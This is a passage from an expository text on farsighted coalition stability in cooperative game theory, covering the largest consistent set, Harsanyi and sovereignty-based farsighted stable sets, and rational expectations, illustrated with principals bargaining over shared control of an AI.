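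Neither answer is very believable, and a small change to the example makes $x$ survive again. Suppose that the talks might also end with principal 1 permanently handing over its computers in return for terms worth 1.5. It might accept, since it gets only 1 during a suspension. A suspension would then carry a real risk, so $x$ would pass the stricter test too. The result depends on whether the supplier could lose its bargaining power during the talks.

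The largest cautious consistent set works rather well for cartels and similar groups, which Mauleon and Vannetelbosch had in mind. They consider games in which outsiders benefit when others join together, members of small coalitions earn more each than members of large ones, anyone gains at once by leaving to be alone, and the coalition of everybody is efficient. In such games, the largest consistent set always includes the coalition of everybody but can include many other arrangements too. The largest cautious consistent set contains only the coalition of everybody, but in some other games it is empty.

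Mauleon and Vannetelbosch also found that small details of the dominance relation can change which arrangements survive. In a three-player example, a partnership between players 1 and 2 gives payoffs of (1, 1, 0). If player 1 leaves, the payoffs become (2, 0, 0). Players 2 and 3 can then form a partnership, which gives (0, 1, 0). Player 3 gets nothing in any of the three states. If every member of a coalition must strictly gain, player 3 won't join player 2, so player 1 can leave safely and the original partnership is not in the largest consistent set. If it is enough that one member gains and nobody loses, player 3 joins, and the partnership survives because player 1 would end up with nothing after leaving. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch note that the looser rule makes sense when members can make each other very small payments. For principals sharing an AI, whether joint control lasts might therefore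 depend on whether a bystander with nothing at stake would help to punish a defector.

### Can the set be empty?

The argument for a largest consistent set does not show that the set has any members, and an empty set would be useless as a test because it would reject every arrangement. If every state allows some move, the empty set meets the definition trivially, since it contains no endings that could deter anybody.

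Chwe showed that the largest consistent set is never empty when two conditions hold. The states must be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there must be no infinite sequence of states in which every later state indirectly dominates every earlier one. Any finite game meets both conditions, with or without transferable utility. An infinite sequence drawn from a finite list has to repeat a state, and that state would then have to indirectly dominate itself, which is impossible because no coalition can prefer a state to itself.

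A model in which influence can vary continuously has uncountably many states, so Chwe's result does not cover it. In *Nonemptiness of the largest consistent set*, Xue (1997) relaxed both of Chwe's conditions to cover such models, including the standard model of competing firms choosing how much to produce. Chwe had also found non-emptiness difficult to prove for games with transferable utility and more than three players. Béal and colleagues used part of Xue's result to prove that every such game has a non-empty largest consistent set.

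The proof concerns the divisions of the total $v(N)$ that give each party at least what it can secure alone. It has two cases. In the first, no coalition smaller than the whole group can secure more than its members could separately. The members of the coalition that completes a chain must all gain from doing so. A smaller coalition has nothing extra to give its members, and the whole group can't all gain because the total is fixed. So no division indirectly dominates another, and all of them are consistent.

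Now suppose that some smaller coalition $S$ can secure more than its members could separately. Choose a division $x$ that gives each member of $S$ more than it could get alone, and no more in total than $S$ can secure. Three moves lead to $x$ from any other division:

1. A party that prefers $x$ to the current division gives one member of $S$ everything above what the parties could each get alone.
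2. Another member of $S$, now left with its minimum, passes all of this surplus to somebody outside $S$.
3. Every member of $S$ now has only its minimum, so they join forces and take $x$.

Since $x$ indirectly dominates every other division, it forms a farsighted stable set on its own. The largest consistent set contains every farsighted stable set, so it contains $x$ and is not empty. (The small creditor of the bankrupt firm used the same manoeuvre, and the proof needs the same generous assumption about what a coalition may impose on outsiders.)

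### Does the test exclude enough?

A solution can avoid being empty by including nearly every outcome. Suzuki and Muto tested this on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interests. Each of two players cooperates or defects. In their main version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suzuki and Muto do not discuss AI, but the players could be two principals who have each promised computing power to a shared AI and can fail to deliver it.

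When the game is played once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is mutual defection. If the players are farsighted and can only move independently, the largest consistent set contains both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual cooperation survives because a player who defects from it gets 5 only until the other, now at 0, defects too, leaving both with 1. Mutual defection survives because a player who starts cooperating alone drops to 0, and the other has no reason to follow.

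If the two can also move together, even without a binding agreement, only mutual cooperation is left. The farsighted stable set is the same in both cases.

It becomes much less sharp once the players have more than two options. Suzuki and Muto let each player choose a probability of cooperating, as a stand-in for a dilemma with many alternatives. In the AI version, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the fractions of the promised computing power that the two principals deliver. The payoffs are

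$$u_1 = 1 - s_1 + 4s_2, \qquad u_2 = 1 - s_2 + 4s_1.$$

Either player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by delivering nothing. The largest consistent set now consists of every outcome that gives both players at least 1, whether or not the players can move together. These outcomes cover three quarters of the area of the square of all possible pairs $(s_1, s_2)$.

For example, the set includes the state in which each principal delivers a tenth of what it promised and gets 1.3. They could agree to deliver everything and get 4 each. But principal 2 might then cut its delivery to 30%, which would raise its own payoff to 4.7 and leave principal 1 with 1.2, slightly less than the 1.3 it started with. Principal 1 could retaliate by delivering nothing, but principal 2 would then have reason to do the same, and both would end with 1. So the lopsided state is also stable, and the risk of ending there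 deters the two from cooperating.

This threat was not available with only two options, because the only way to cheat a cooperating partner was to defect completely, which left the partner with 0. The partner would then defect too, so the lopsided state could not last and therefore could not deter anybody. Partial cheating can leave the victim with enough that it would lose by defecting in return, so the lopsided state can last and deter defection. The version with many options seems more relevant, since real agreements about an AI would have many possible terms. Suzuki and Muto report similar results when the number of options is large but finite.

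The farsighted stable set does better here if the two players can move together. With two exceptions, each such set consists of a single Pareto-optimal outcome that gives both players more than 1. In the exceptions, the set contains mutual defection and an efficient outcome that gives one player only 1. Suzuki and Muto conclude that the largest consistent set is not a useful guide to behaviour in this game, while the farsighted stable set gives a sharp prediction. However, the prediction is sharp only about efficiency, because full cooperation and the lopsided state with payoffs of 1.2 and 4.7 each form a farsighted stable set, and the theory doesn't determine which will occur. If the players can only move independently, even efficiency isn't guaranteed, because every outcome that gives both of them at least 1 belongs to some farsighted stable set.

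Béal and colleagues found a still more extreme case, in which utility is transferable, there are at least four players, and any two separate coalitions strictly gain by merging. Every efficient division that gives each player at least its solo payoff is then in the largest consistent set, even one in which a single player takes the entire surplus. This is because, whatever coalition moves, some stable ending leaves one of its members with only its solo payoff.

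The cautious test can also be surprisingly strict, throwing out most of the core when certain parties hold a veto. In the bankrupt firm, no coalition can secure anything without all three large creditors. Béal and colleagues show that a large creditor who gets nothing risks nothing by moving, because any later chain must end with each of the three getting something. The small creditor can count on at least 4 of the 7 at every possible stable ending, so it would upset any division that gave it less. The core allows the small creditor *at most* 4 and lets one large creditor take everything. The result also depends on the parties being able to pay one another freely, so applying the numbers to influence over an AI would be rash.

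Chwe responds to the charge of permissiveness by saying that the largest consistent set is a deliberately weak solution. In Mauleon and Vannetelbosch's words, it "rules out with confidence", but it is not good at predicting what will happen. Dutta and Vohra also consider it good at identifying states that cannot be stable, but they show that a state may survive only because of a threat that nobody would sensibly carry out.

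That defence seems fair, provided that we draw firm conclusions only when an arrangement is excluded. When principal 1 can rent out its computers, the exclusion of $x$ is strong evidence against the present weights, because principal 1 gains in every stable ending. With the original numbers, the survival of $x$ is much weaker evidence for the weights, because it shows only that a suspension might achieve nothing. Principals 2 and 3 would be unwise to rely on that possibility if principal 1 thinks they are likely to give in.

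## What may a group that leaves impose on those who stay?

Béal and colleagues let the small creditor of the bankrupt firm hand the entire estate to a rival because they followed a convention of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Harsanyi kept this convention when he replaced direct dominance with indirect dominance, and Ray and Vohra argue that he should have dropped it.

Under this convention, every state is a division of the total that all the parties can produce together, and each party gets at least what it could get alone. (Game theorists call such a division an *imputation*.) A coalition $S$ can move from any division to any other division $y$, provided that it can secure its own part of $y$. With transferable utility, this means

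$$\sum_{i \in S} y_i \le v(S).$$

Nothing restricts the rest of $y$, so the coalition that moves also sets the payoffs of everyone outside it. It can take from one outsider to give to another, and it can even award outsiders more than they can produce without it.

This convention makes no difference to the core, where the outsiders' payoffs only complete the list. Ray and Vohra consider it harmless for the vNM stable set too, since direct dominance involves a single move and compares only the movers' payoffs. In a chain, however, someone else has to move next, and whether they want to depends on what they have at that point. A coalition that sets the outsiders' payoffs can therefore choose who will be discontented after its move.

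### How to upset an equal split

Suppose that three principals run an AI that is worth 12 to them together. Any two of them could run a lesser version worth 6, and one alone could produce nothing. Assume for now that they can transfer value freely, as they could if they cared only about revenue. (Ray and Vohra use the same game with all the numbers halved.)

The core contains every division in which nobody gets more than 6, because any two principals then have at least the 6 that they could secure by leaving. The equal split (4, 4, 4) looks especially safe, since each pair gets 8. Under Harsanyi's rule, (3, 3, 6) nevertheless upsets it in three moves:

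| Who moves | New division | What each mover has before moving | What each mover gets at the end | Payoffs imposed on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (12, 0, 0) | 4 | 6 | 12 for principal 1, 0 for principal 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 12) | 0 | 3 | 0 for principal 1, 12 for principal 3 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 | 6 for principal 3 |

Every mover gains by the end and can secure its own part of the new division, which is nothing for a principal alone and 6 for the pair. But the imposed payoffs make little sense. After principal 3 leaves, the other two can produce only 6, yet principal 1 receives 12. When principals 1 and 2 leave together at the end, principal 3 is alone and can produce nothing, yet it receives the 6 for which it started the chain.

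### What Harsanyi's rule makes stable

A *Harsanyi stable set* is a farsighted stable set in a game where movers may choose the payoffs of outsiders in this way. Béal and colleagues found all such sets for games with transferable utility. Suppose that some coalition smaller than the whole group can secure more than its members could separately. Then every Harsanyi stable set contains just one division $x$. A division $x$ forms such a set exactly when there is a coalition $S$, smaller than the whole group, with

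$$x_i > v(\{i\}) \text{ for every member } i \text{ of } S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le v(S).$$

Any division that meets these conditions indirectly dominates all the others, by the three-move chain that Béal and colleagues used to prove that the largest consistent set is not empty. A division must also meet the conditions to indirectly dominate any other. As in that proof, the whole group can't make the last move into $x$, so a smaller coalition must. That coalition must be able to secure its part of $x$, and its members must end up with more than they had, which was at least what they could get alone. A stable set cannot contain two divisions, because at least one of them would have to dominate something outside the set. That division would meet the conditions, so it would dominate the other.

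The *interior* of the core consists of the divisions that give every coalition smaller than the whole group strictly more than it can secure. Any such coalition would therefore have something to lose by leaving. None can meet the second condition, so the theorem excludes every division in the interior. In the game with three principals, a division is stable under the Harsanyi rule if everybody gets something and somebody gets at least 6. For example, (1, 1, 10) is stable but (4, 4, 4) is not.

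Ray and Vohra also point out that a party that contributes nothing to any coalition can receive a positive payoff. Suppose that a fourth principal joins the three but adds nothing to the worth of any coalition. The division (3, 3, 0, 6) meets both conditions, with principals 1 and 2 as the coalition $S$. It is therefore stable under Harsanyi's rule, and the fourth principal receives half of the total.

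### Coalitional sovereignty

Ray and Vohra's repair starts with a different description of a state. A state now records which groups exist, and it gives each group a division that the group can actually produce. If principal 3 has left, for example, the state can't award 12 to principals 1 and 2. Two conditions then govern moves by a coalition $T$:

- *Untouched groups keep what they have.* If an existing group shares no member with $T$, the move changes neither its membership nor its payoffs.
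- *Movers control their own affairs.* At any state, $T$ can form, stay together and choose any efficient division of what it can secure.

Ray and Vohra call this principle *coalitional sovereignty*. The two conditions don't specify what happens to the rest of a group that $T$ breaks up, such as principals 2 and 3 when principal 1 leaves them. For some of their results, Ray and Vohra add a default rule that those left behind stay together and their payoffs all rise, all fall or all remain the same, so a principal that leaves can't choose which of its former partners bears the loss.

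The details of this rule can matter. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma in Vohra and Ray's later paper. The lemma holds under an added condition on those left behind, which requires, among other things, that their new groups and payoffs not depend on what was happening in other groups before the split.

Without sovereignty, movers could still set the payoffs of those they leave. Every efficient division that gives everybody something would then be stable on its own, even with the changed description of a state. For example, principal 3 could start a move from (4, 4, 4) to (1, 1, 10) by leaving and assigning principal 1 the whole 6 that the remaining two can produce. Principal 2, now with nothing, would leave too. All three would then have nothing, so they would agree to (1, 1, 10). The default rule blocks this chain because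 principals 1 and 2 must both drop below 4 after principal 3 leaves. Since they share 6, each still has more than 2, so neither will help bring about a division in which it gets 1.

The exclusion and withdrawal examples don't have this problem, because each state in their tables fixes everyone's payoff and a mover can't choose what outsiders get. The same is true of *hedonic games*, in which each coalition has only one possible division of payoffs. Ray and Vohra exempt earlier farsighted results about those games from their criticism.

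For a shared AI, the protection of untouched groups may be too strong an assumption. Suppose that two principals have already left and run their own system. If a third then leaves with a more powerful system, the first two's system could lose much of its value, even though their group is untouched. Ray and Vohra's condition assumes there are no such side effects, and they note that games with side effects would need a modified version. The other condition assumes that a coalition can take whatever it needs to secure its payoff. Whether it can will vary from one project to another.

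In some conflicts, a coalition can take things from outsiders by force. James Jordan studied "pillage games", in which a coalition can change the allocation if it has more power than those who would lose, and power depends on who currently has what. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"*, show that foresight makes no difference in these games. Everyone who would lose by the end of a chain of moves resists from the start, so the first coalition to move must be strong enough to overcome all of them, and could therefore make the whole change in one step. Pillage games may describe a struggle over a shared AI better than the sovereignty conditions do, if control of the system brings enough power to override any agreement about who owns what.

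### Separable divisions

Where the sovereignty conditions hold, Ray and Vohra can identify every division that forms a farsighted stable set by itself. They call these divisions *separable*. Let $u$ be an efficient division, meaning that nobody could get more without somebody else getting less. If $u$ is separable, then whenever non-overlapping coalitions that together leave out at least one party can each secure their own part of $u$, some coalition among the remaining parties can also secure its part.

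The definition is simpler when separate coalitions never lose by merging. Then $u$ is separable if, whenever a coalition can secure its part of $u$ without the others, the others can also secure theirs without it. The division (3, 3, 6) fails because principals 1 and 2 can secure 3 each without principal 3, but principal 3 can't secure 6 without them. The equal split passes because no principal can secure 4 alone and no pair can secure 8. Every division in the interior of the core is separable for the same reason.

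Every separable division is also in the core. Suppose that some coalition could do better than $u$ on its own. It could then secure its part of $u$, so by separability another coalition among the remaining members could secure its own part, then another, until everybody was included. The first coalition would be better off than at $u$ and nobody would be worse off, which is impossible if $u$ is efficient.

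Ray and Vohra prove that the set of all states with payoffs $u$ is a farsighted stable set if and only if $u$ is separable. The set can contain more than one state because different groupings can sometimes produce the same payoffs. The theorem doesn't require transferable utility, so it could apply to influence over an AI as well as to revenue. It doesn't cover the exclusion example, where what a coalition can secure depends on who still has a vote.

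Internal stability is trivial when all the states in a set have the same payoffs, since nobody can gain by moving between them. For external stability, there must be a chain to $u$ from every other state. Ray and Vohra build it in two stages:

1. *Breaking up.* Find a party that has less than it would get at $u$ and belongs to a group with others. It leaves to be alone. Repeat this until every party that would gain from $u$ is alone. The process must end because each departure adds a group of one.
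2. *Regrouping.* The parties that are not waiting to gain already have at least their part of $u$, so their groups can secure those parts. By separability, some coalition of the waiting parties can secure its part too, and it forms. Repeat this until nobody is waiting. If everybody was waiting, they simply form the groups that produce $u$.

Each mover has less than its part of $u$ when it moves, so each gains by the end. Under sovereignty, groups that have formed keep their payoffs while others are still forming. Everyone ends with at least their part of $u$, and nobody can have more because $u$ is efficient.

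If $u$ is not separable, some coalitions can secure their parts of $u$ while no coalition among the remaining parties can. Suppose those coalitions have formed, their members get at least as much as at $u$, and everyone else is alone. The members have no reason to start a move towards $u$, and the remaining parties can neither disturb them nor produce the rest of $u$. No chain leads from this state to $u$, so $u$ can't be a stable set by itself.

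### Returning to the equal split

With these rules, (4, 4, 4) upsets (3, 3, 6):

1. Principal 1 leaves. It has 3, drops to nothing and expects to end with 4.
2. Principals 2 and 3 now have only 6 between them, so at least one of them has less than 4. That one leaves.
3. All three now have nothing, so they get back together and divide the 12 equally.

This works however principals 2 and 3 share the 6, so principal 1 doesn't have to dictate anything. Under Harsanyi's rule, the whole group could never make the last move because every state already divided the full 12, but here the departures destroy value that the three can recover only together.

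The opposite chain is harder to complete. Suppose principal 3 leaves the equal split hoping to get 6, and the other two divide the rest equally. They then have 3 each, which is what (3, 3, 6) would give them, so neither has a reason to continue the chain.

Under the default rule, Ray and Vohra prove in the supplement that the divisions in the interior of the core are the only farsighted stable sets of this game, each one forming a set by itself. No division is stable under both theories:

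| Division | Position relative to the core | Harsanyi stable set by itself? | Stable by itself with sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | interior | no | yes |
| (5, 4, 3) | interior | no | yes |
| (3, 3, 6) | edge | yes | no |
| (0, 6, 6) | edge | no | no |
| (1, 1, 10) | outside | yes | no |

The same reversal occurs in the example of the bankrupt firm. The small creditor could count on at least 4 of the 7 only because it could dictate its rivals' payoffs. With sovereignty, a small creditor who leaves has nothing to give anyone, and the Shapley value, (2, 2, 2, 1), forms a stable set by itself because it is in the interior of the core.

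So a division in the interior of the core is safe from farsighted principals as well as myopic ones, in the sense that it can serve as a stable standard by itself. This is encouraging for joint control wherever every smaller group would do strictly worse on its own, but less so for a principal who wants to keep its present share, because the division (5, 4, 3) also upsets (4, 4, 4). Principal 1 leaves, principals 2 and 3 can't get 4 and 3 out of a total of 6, so one of them leaves too, and all three return on the new terms. Principal 1 has a reason to leave an equal split if everybody expects the breakup to end at (5, 4, 3), but nobody has one if they expect any breakup to end in an equal split. The three share the AI in every stable set of this game, but the theory doesn't determine their shares.

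When a stable set contains only one division, everyone knows where a chain will end. As Ray and Vohra put it, "all roads lead to Rome". This avoids some of the doubts about whether movers would choose their best move.

The losses along the way may be large, though. In the chain from (3, 3, 6) to (4, 4, 4), the project collapses completely before it recovers. If the payoffs are again annual and the AI will be useful for three more years, principal 1 gains only if the collapse lasts less than nine months.

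### When one principal is indispensable

Some games have no separable division. Suppose principal 1 owns the only suitable computers but needs at least one partner to use them. Principal 1 and either partner can produce 1, all three can also produce only 1, and no other coalition can produce anything. The core contains a single division, (1, 0, 0), because whenever a partner gets something, principal 1 and the other partner could take it for themselves. This division is not separable because principals 2 and 3 can secure their part of it, which is nothing, but principal 1 can't secure 1 alone.

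Stable sets still exist, but each contains many divisions. Ray and Vohra show that, under the default rule, you get a stable set by fixing principal 1's payoff at any number $c$ between 0 and 1 and including every way of dividing the remaining $1 - c$ between the partners. If principal 1 gets less than $c$, it can leave, which leaves everyone with nothing, and then return on better terms. If it gets more than $c$, the two partners can do the same by leaving together. The partners can't do this to each other, because if principal 2 leaves alone, principals 1 and 3 can still produce the full 1 and don't need principal 2 back.

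The core gives the supplier everything, whereas farsighted partners who act together could hold it to a half or a tenth. But the partners can no longer do this if all three together produce even slightly more than 1, say $1 + \delta$ for a small positive $\delta$. The core then has an interior, in which each partner gets less than $\delta$, and Ray and Vohra prove that the divisions in the interior are the only stable ones. With $\delta = 0.01$, the supplier gets more than 0.99.

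The older sets are no longer externally stable. Since each partner adds $\delta$ to the group, such a set can no longer give a partner less than $\delta$, and it ends at $(c, 1-c, \delta)$. But principals 1 and 2 can produce $c$ and $1-c$ without principal 3. No outcome in the set gives either of them more, and principal 3 can't force them to readmit it.

Real negotiations seem unlikely to depend on a 1% difference in output. A principal that supplies something indispensable shouldn't rely on either prediction without knowing how much each partner adds.

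### When does a stable set exist?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that a theory of stable sets would need fundamental change if some game turned out not to have one. With non-transferable utility, three parties are enough to produce such a game, both for their sets and for farsighted ones. It is a version of the "roommate problem", in which each party prefers a different partner:

| Partners | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
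|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three together can do no better than copy one of these rows. If principals 1 and 2 are partners, principal 2 would rather join principal 3, who is alone and agrees. Principal 3 would then rather join principal 1, and principal 1 would rather join principal 2, which completes a ring. Longer chains don't change this, because only the principal left out would want to go round the ring the other way, and that principal can't break up a pair alone. This ring is like the one with no vNM stable set, so there is no farsighted stable set either.

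If payments let each pair divide its total of 5 as it liked, the three equal splits (2.5, 2.5, 0), (2.5, 0, 2.5) and (0, 2.5, 2.5) would together form a farsighted stable set. Only the excluded principal would want to move from one split to another, and sovereignty prevents it from interfering with the pair. This solution isn't available to three companies that want control of an AI and won't accept money instead. They might still stop changing partners, but the theory can't be used to identify a standard they could settle on.

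Harsanyi's rule gives the roommate game a stable set, but only by allowing interference. Starting from (0, 3, 2), principal 1 can move to (0, 0, 2), which takes everything from principal 2. Principal 2 is then willing to join principal 1 at (3, 2, 0). Bhattacharya and Brosi (2011) proved in *An existence result for farsighted stable sets of games* that practically every game with finitely many players has a stable set of this type, with or without side payments. Their proof requires only that payoffs be bounded across the outcomes that give every player at least as much as it would get alone. Ray and Vohra attribute such broad results partly to the neglect of feasibility and sovereignty.

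Under sovereignty, a farsighted stable set can exist even in a game that has no von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set. Lucas's ten-player game is an example. Its players form five natural pairs, with 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together, and so on. Each pair can secure 1, all ten players together can secure 5, and the five odd-numbered players can secure 4. Some other combinations of three or four players can secure 2 or 3. The core has no interior, because every core division gives each pair exactly the 1 that it can secure, but some core divisions are still separable. One of them gives each odd-numbered player 0.9 and each even-numbered player 0.1. Only natural pairs and combinations of them can secure what this division gives them. If some pairs leave, the remaining players are also in pairs and can secure their parts. This division is therefore a farsighted stable set by itself.

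Diamantoudi and Xue had already found a stable set for Lucas's game under Harsanyi's rule, in which each odd-numbered player gets 0.8 and each even-numbered player gets 0.2. That set isn't separable, because the odd-numbered players can secure their total of 4 without the even-numbered players, who then can't secure anything.

Ray and Vohra conjectured in 2013 that, under their conditions, every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set. In the 2015 supplement they still considered the question open, although all their examples suggested that the answer was yes. Their theorem proves this for every game with a separable division. Vohra and Ray add that, under mild restrictions, farsighted stable sets exist in simple games, where a coalition either wins a fixed prize to divide or gets nothing. Neither result covers every game with transferable utility. A related paper, *von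 Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems* (2026), studies firms and workers who can bargain over salaries, but it uses direct dominance and leaves the farsighted version to future research.

Ray and Vohra also suggested that if a game has a stable set with only one division, it has no stable sets with several. This holds in their examples with transferable utility, but not in job markets where couples look for work together. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* shows that a single matching of workers to jobs is a farsighted stable set exactly when no coalition can block it, and that a market with such a matching can also have stable sets with several matchings. Principals who can't compensate one another might likewise have one convention that fixes a single bargain and another that allows several.

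## Which next move should the principals expect?

A principal thinking of leaving a shared AI often can't tell where the chain of moves will end, because those who move later have a choice. The principal can hope for the best stable ending under the farsighted stable set, or be deterred by the worst under the largest consistent set. Either ending may be one that nobody would choose when the time came.

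### Hope, fear and inconsistency

Dutta and Vohra show what goes wrong in three small games. Two of them extend Xue's example, in which player 1 can move from $a$ to $b$ and player 2 can then move from $b$ to $c$. These two games add a state $d$, which player 2 can choose instead of $c$. Nobody can move from $c$ or $d$. Both players get 1 at $a$ and nothing at $b$.

| Defector | Payoffs at *c* | Payoffs at *d* | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set | Where player 2 would go |
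|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimistic | (10, 10) | (0, 20) | *c*, *d* | *a*, *c*, *d* | *d* |
| Over-cautious | (10, 20) | (0, 10) | *c*, *d* | *a*, *c*, *d* | *c* |

When player 2 gets 20 at $d$, player 1 should stay at $a$, because it would end up with nothing if it left. The farsighted stable set still excludes $a$, since player 1 may hope that player 2 will choose $c$. When player 2 gets 20 at $c$ instead, player 1 should leave and collect 10, but the largest consistent set still includes $a$, since player 1 may fear that player 2 will choose $d$. Swapping player 2's payoffs reverses what player 1 should do but changes neither solution, because both require only that player 2 gain by moving from $b$, and it gains either way.

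The third game has three players and can be pictured as a choice between two charters for a shared AI, $a$ and $b$, which each give everybody a payoff of 1. Principal 1 can halt the AI under charter $a$, and principal 2 can halt it under charter $b$. Everybody gets 0 while it is halted (state $c$), and principal 3 then decides whom to restart it with. Restarting with principal 2 gives (0, 3, 3), and restarting with principal 1 gives (3, 0, 3).

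The farsighted stable set excludes both charters, because principal 1 would halt the AI under charter $a$ in the hope that principal 3 picks principal 1 as a partner, and principal 2 would do the same under charter $b$. Excluding both is a mistake, since principal 3 can't pick both partners. The largest consistent set has the opposite flaw. It keeps both charters because each potential defector fears that principal 3 will pick the other. If everyone expects principal 3 to choose principal 2, only charter $a$ is safe, and if everyone expects it to choose principal 1, only charter $b$ is. Principal 3 gets a payoff of 3 either way, so its choice can't be predicted from its payoffs.

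In 1998, Xue proposed testing whole paths of moves for stability instead of single states. This often solves the problem in the two-player games. In the game with two charters, however, a defection can lead to more than one stable path, and Dutta and Vohra point out that the choice between optimism and pessimism then returns.

### One expectation for everybody

Their own remedy is to write down what everyone expects. An *expectation function* assigns to each state $x$ the state $f(x)$ that will follow it and the coalition $S(x)$ that will make the move. If nobody will move, $f(x) = x$ and the state is *stationary*. Every expected path must reach a stationary state after finitely many moves, and $f^*(x)$ denotes the one reached from $x$. All the players share the same expectation, which depends only on the current state.

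An expectation is *rational* if it meets three conditions:

1. If $x$ is stationary, no coalition $T$ can move to a state $y$ with $u_i(f^*(y)) > u_i(x)$ for every member $i$ of $T$.
2. If $x$ is not stationary, everyone who moves on the expected path prefers its end, $f^*(x)$, to the state they move from.
3. If $x$ is not stationary, $S(x)$ has no other move, to some state $y$, with $u_i(f^*(y)) > u_i(f^*(x))$ for every member $i$ of $S(x)$.

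The third condition is *maximality*. It makes player 2 choose whichever of $c$ and $d$ it prefers, which gives the sensible answer in both two-player games. Using a single function ensures consistency, since $f(c)$ can't be two states at once. The stationary states of a rational expectation form a *rational expectations farsighted stable set*. The game with two charters has two such sets, one for each guess about principal 3.

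The *strong* version extends maximality to every coalition that shares at least one member with $S(x)$, because a joint move needs everyone's consent and any member could refuse and join another group instead. Sometimes this condition can't be met. Suppose the three principals of the roommate problem, who each prefer a different partner, start alone with nothing, and any pair is permanent. If everyone expects principals 1 and 2 to pair up, the pair has no better joint move. But principal 2 would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2 by joining principal 3, who would otherwise get nothing. The same problem arises for the other two pairs, and staying alone isn't stable either, because any two principals gain by pairing. Dutta and Vohra use a game of this form to show that a strong set may not exist when an ordinary one does.

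### The suspension again

The withdrawal example shows how much can depend on which move the principals expect. Principal 1 has suspended its supply of computing power, and the three principals at $y$ can either restore the old weights $x$, worth (2, 4, 4), or agree on $z$, worth (4, 3, 3). Principal 1 prefers $z$ and the others prefer $x$, so neither outcome is better for all three and maximality allows both. The strong version also allows both, because the three can move from $y$ only by acting together.

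If everyone expects the talks to end at $z$, principal 1 suspends supply to raise its payoff from 2 to 4. This ends the old bargain, and the stable set is $\{z\}$. If everyone expects the talks to end at $x$, a suspension achieves nothing, so the old bargain holds and the stable set is $\{x, z\}$. The first set is the farsighted stable set and the second is the largest consistent set, so each of these older solutions is correct under one of the two expectations.

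The same pattern appears if the principals could settle on any of ten bargains, all better for everyone than a suspension, and the interests of principal 1, the supplier, are opposed to those of the other two. Rank the bargains from worst to best for the supplier. If everyone expects the talks after a suspension to end at the fourth, the supplier will upset any of the three below it but has no reason to upset the other seven. The expected outcome of a suspension is therefore the worst bargain the supplier will accept. The farsighted stable set puts this minimum at the supplier's favourite bargain and the largest consistent set puts it at the supplier's least favourite, but a shared expectation could put it anywhere between.

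Principal 1 might also be unsure. Suppose again that the payoffs are annual, that the AI will be useful for three more years, and that a suspension lasts one year. If $p$ is the probability that the talks end at $z$, principal 1 expects

$$1 + 2\,[4p + 2(1-p)] = 5 + 4p$$

from a suspension and 6 from staying. It should suspend supply only if $p$ is more than a quarter. With a suspension of eighteen months, $p$ would have to be more than a half. Principals 2 and 3 therefore don't need to convince principal 1 that they will never give in, only that they probably won't.

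In some versions of the example, the payoffs determine which move the principals should expect. If principal 1 can rent out its computers and get 2.5 at $y$, it will never agree to go back to $x$, so everyone has to expect $z$. In the original version, the principals would have to base their expectation on something else, such as how earlier disputes ended. They could also write a clause into the charter requiring supply to resume on the old terms. All three could still agree to waive that clause once the AI was idle, so it would protect $x$ only by making them expect $x$.

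### What changes when one voter has a veto

In voting games, a shared expectation can give very different results from the farsighted stable set. Dutta and Vohra's main example is the previous section's game with an indispensable supplier, where principal 1 and either partner can win the full payoff of 1, so in voting terms principal 1 has a veto. Each farsighted stable set of this game fixes principal 1's payoff but not how the partners split the rest.

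Suppose principal 1's fixed payoff is 0.4. The division (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) then gives principal 1 too much. The two partners leave together, all payoffs fall to zero, and all three principals return on terms that must be better for both partners, such as (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). From (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the partners also leave together, but the new terms must be something like (0.4, 0.15, 0.45). Both chains pass through the same state, where everyone gets zero. A single expectation about what follows that state would have to give each partner more than 0.4, but only 0.6 is available for the two of them. Therefore, none of these farsighted stable sets can come from a rational expectation.

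Dutta and Vohra construct a set that does. With the same 0.4, it contains three bargains:

| In the winning group | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

After any collapse, everyone expects the three-way bargain, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Principal 1 would like to replace it with one of the other outcomes in the set by leaving and coming back with a single partner. From a state where everybody has nothing, principals 1 and 2 would both gain by settling on (0.7, 0.3, 0), so this chain counts as indirect dominance and the set is not a farsighted stable set. But principal 1 stays because it expects that all three would return to the three-way bargain if it left. At (0.7, 0.3, 0), principal 3 would like principal 2 to leave with it, but principal 2 would gain nothing because it already has the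 0.3 it would get afterwards.

The supplier's share varies here, unlike in a farsighted stable set. The supplier gets 0.4 or 0.7, and each partner gets 0.3 or nothing. The starting figure of 0.4 is still arbitrary, since any number strictly between 0 and 1 would work. Consistent expectations limit what can happen within a convention but don't determine which convention the principals will have.

Some voting games keep the same stable set under the strong test. If any two of three principals can win and nobody has a veto, the set of three bargains in which two principals take half each still passes. For games with a veto player, Dutta and Vohra prove that a strong set exists in every case but one, which they leave open. In that case, a winning group has three members, exactly one of whom has a veto, and would lose if any one of them left.

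### When the choice of move stops mattering

The problem also disappears when every state in a farsighted stable set gives the same payoffs, because each player then has only one payoff to expect. Dutta and Vohra prove that such a set always passes the strong test. The equal split (4, 4, 4) from the previous section passes for this reason, and so does $\{z\}$ in the withdrawal example. But $z$ isn't the only possible answer in that example, since $\{x, z\}$ passes too.

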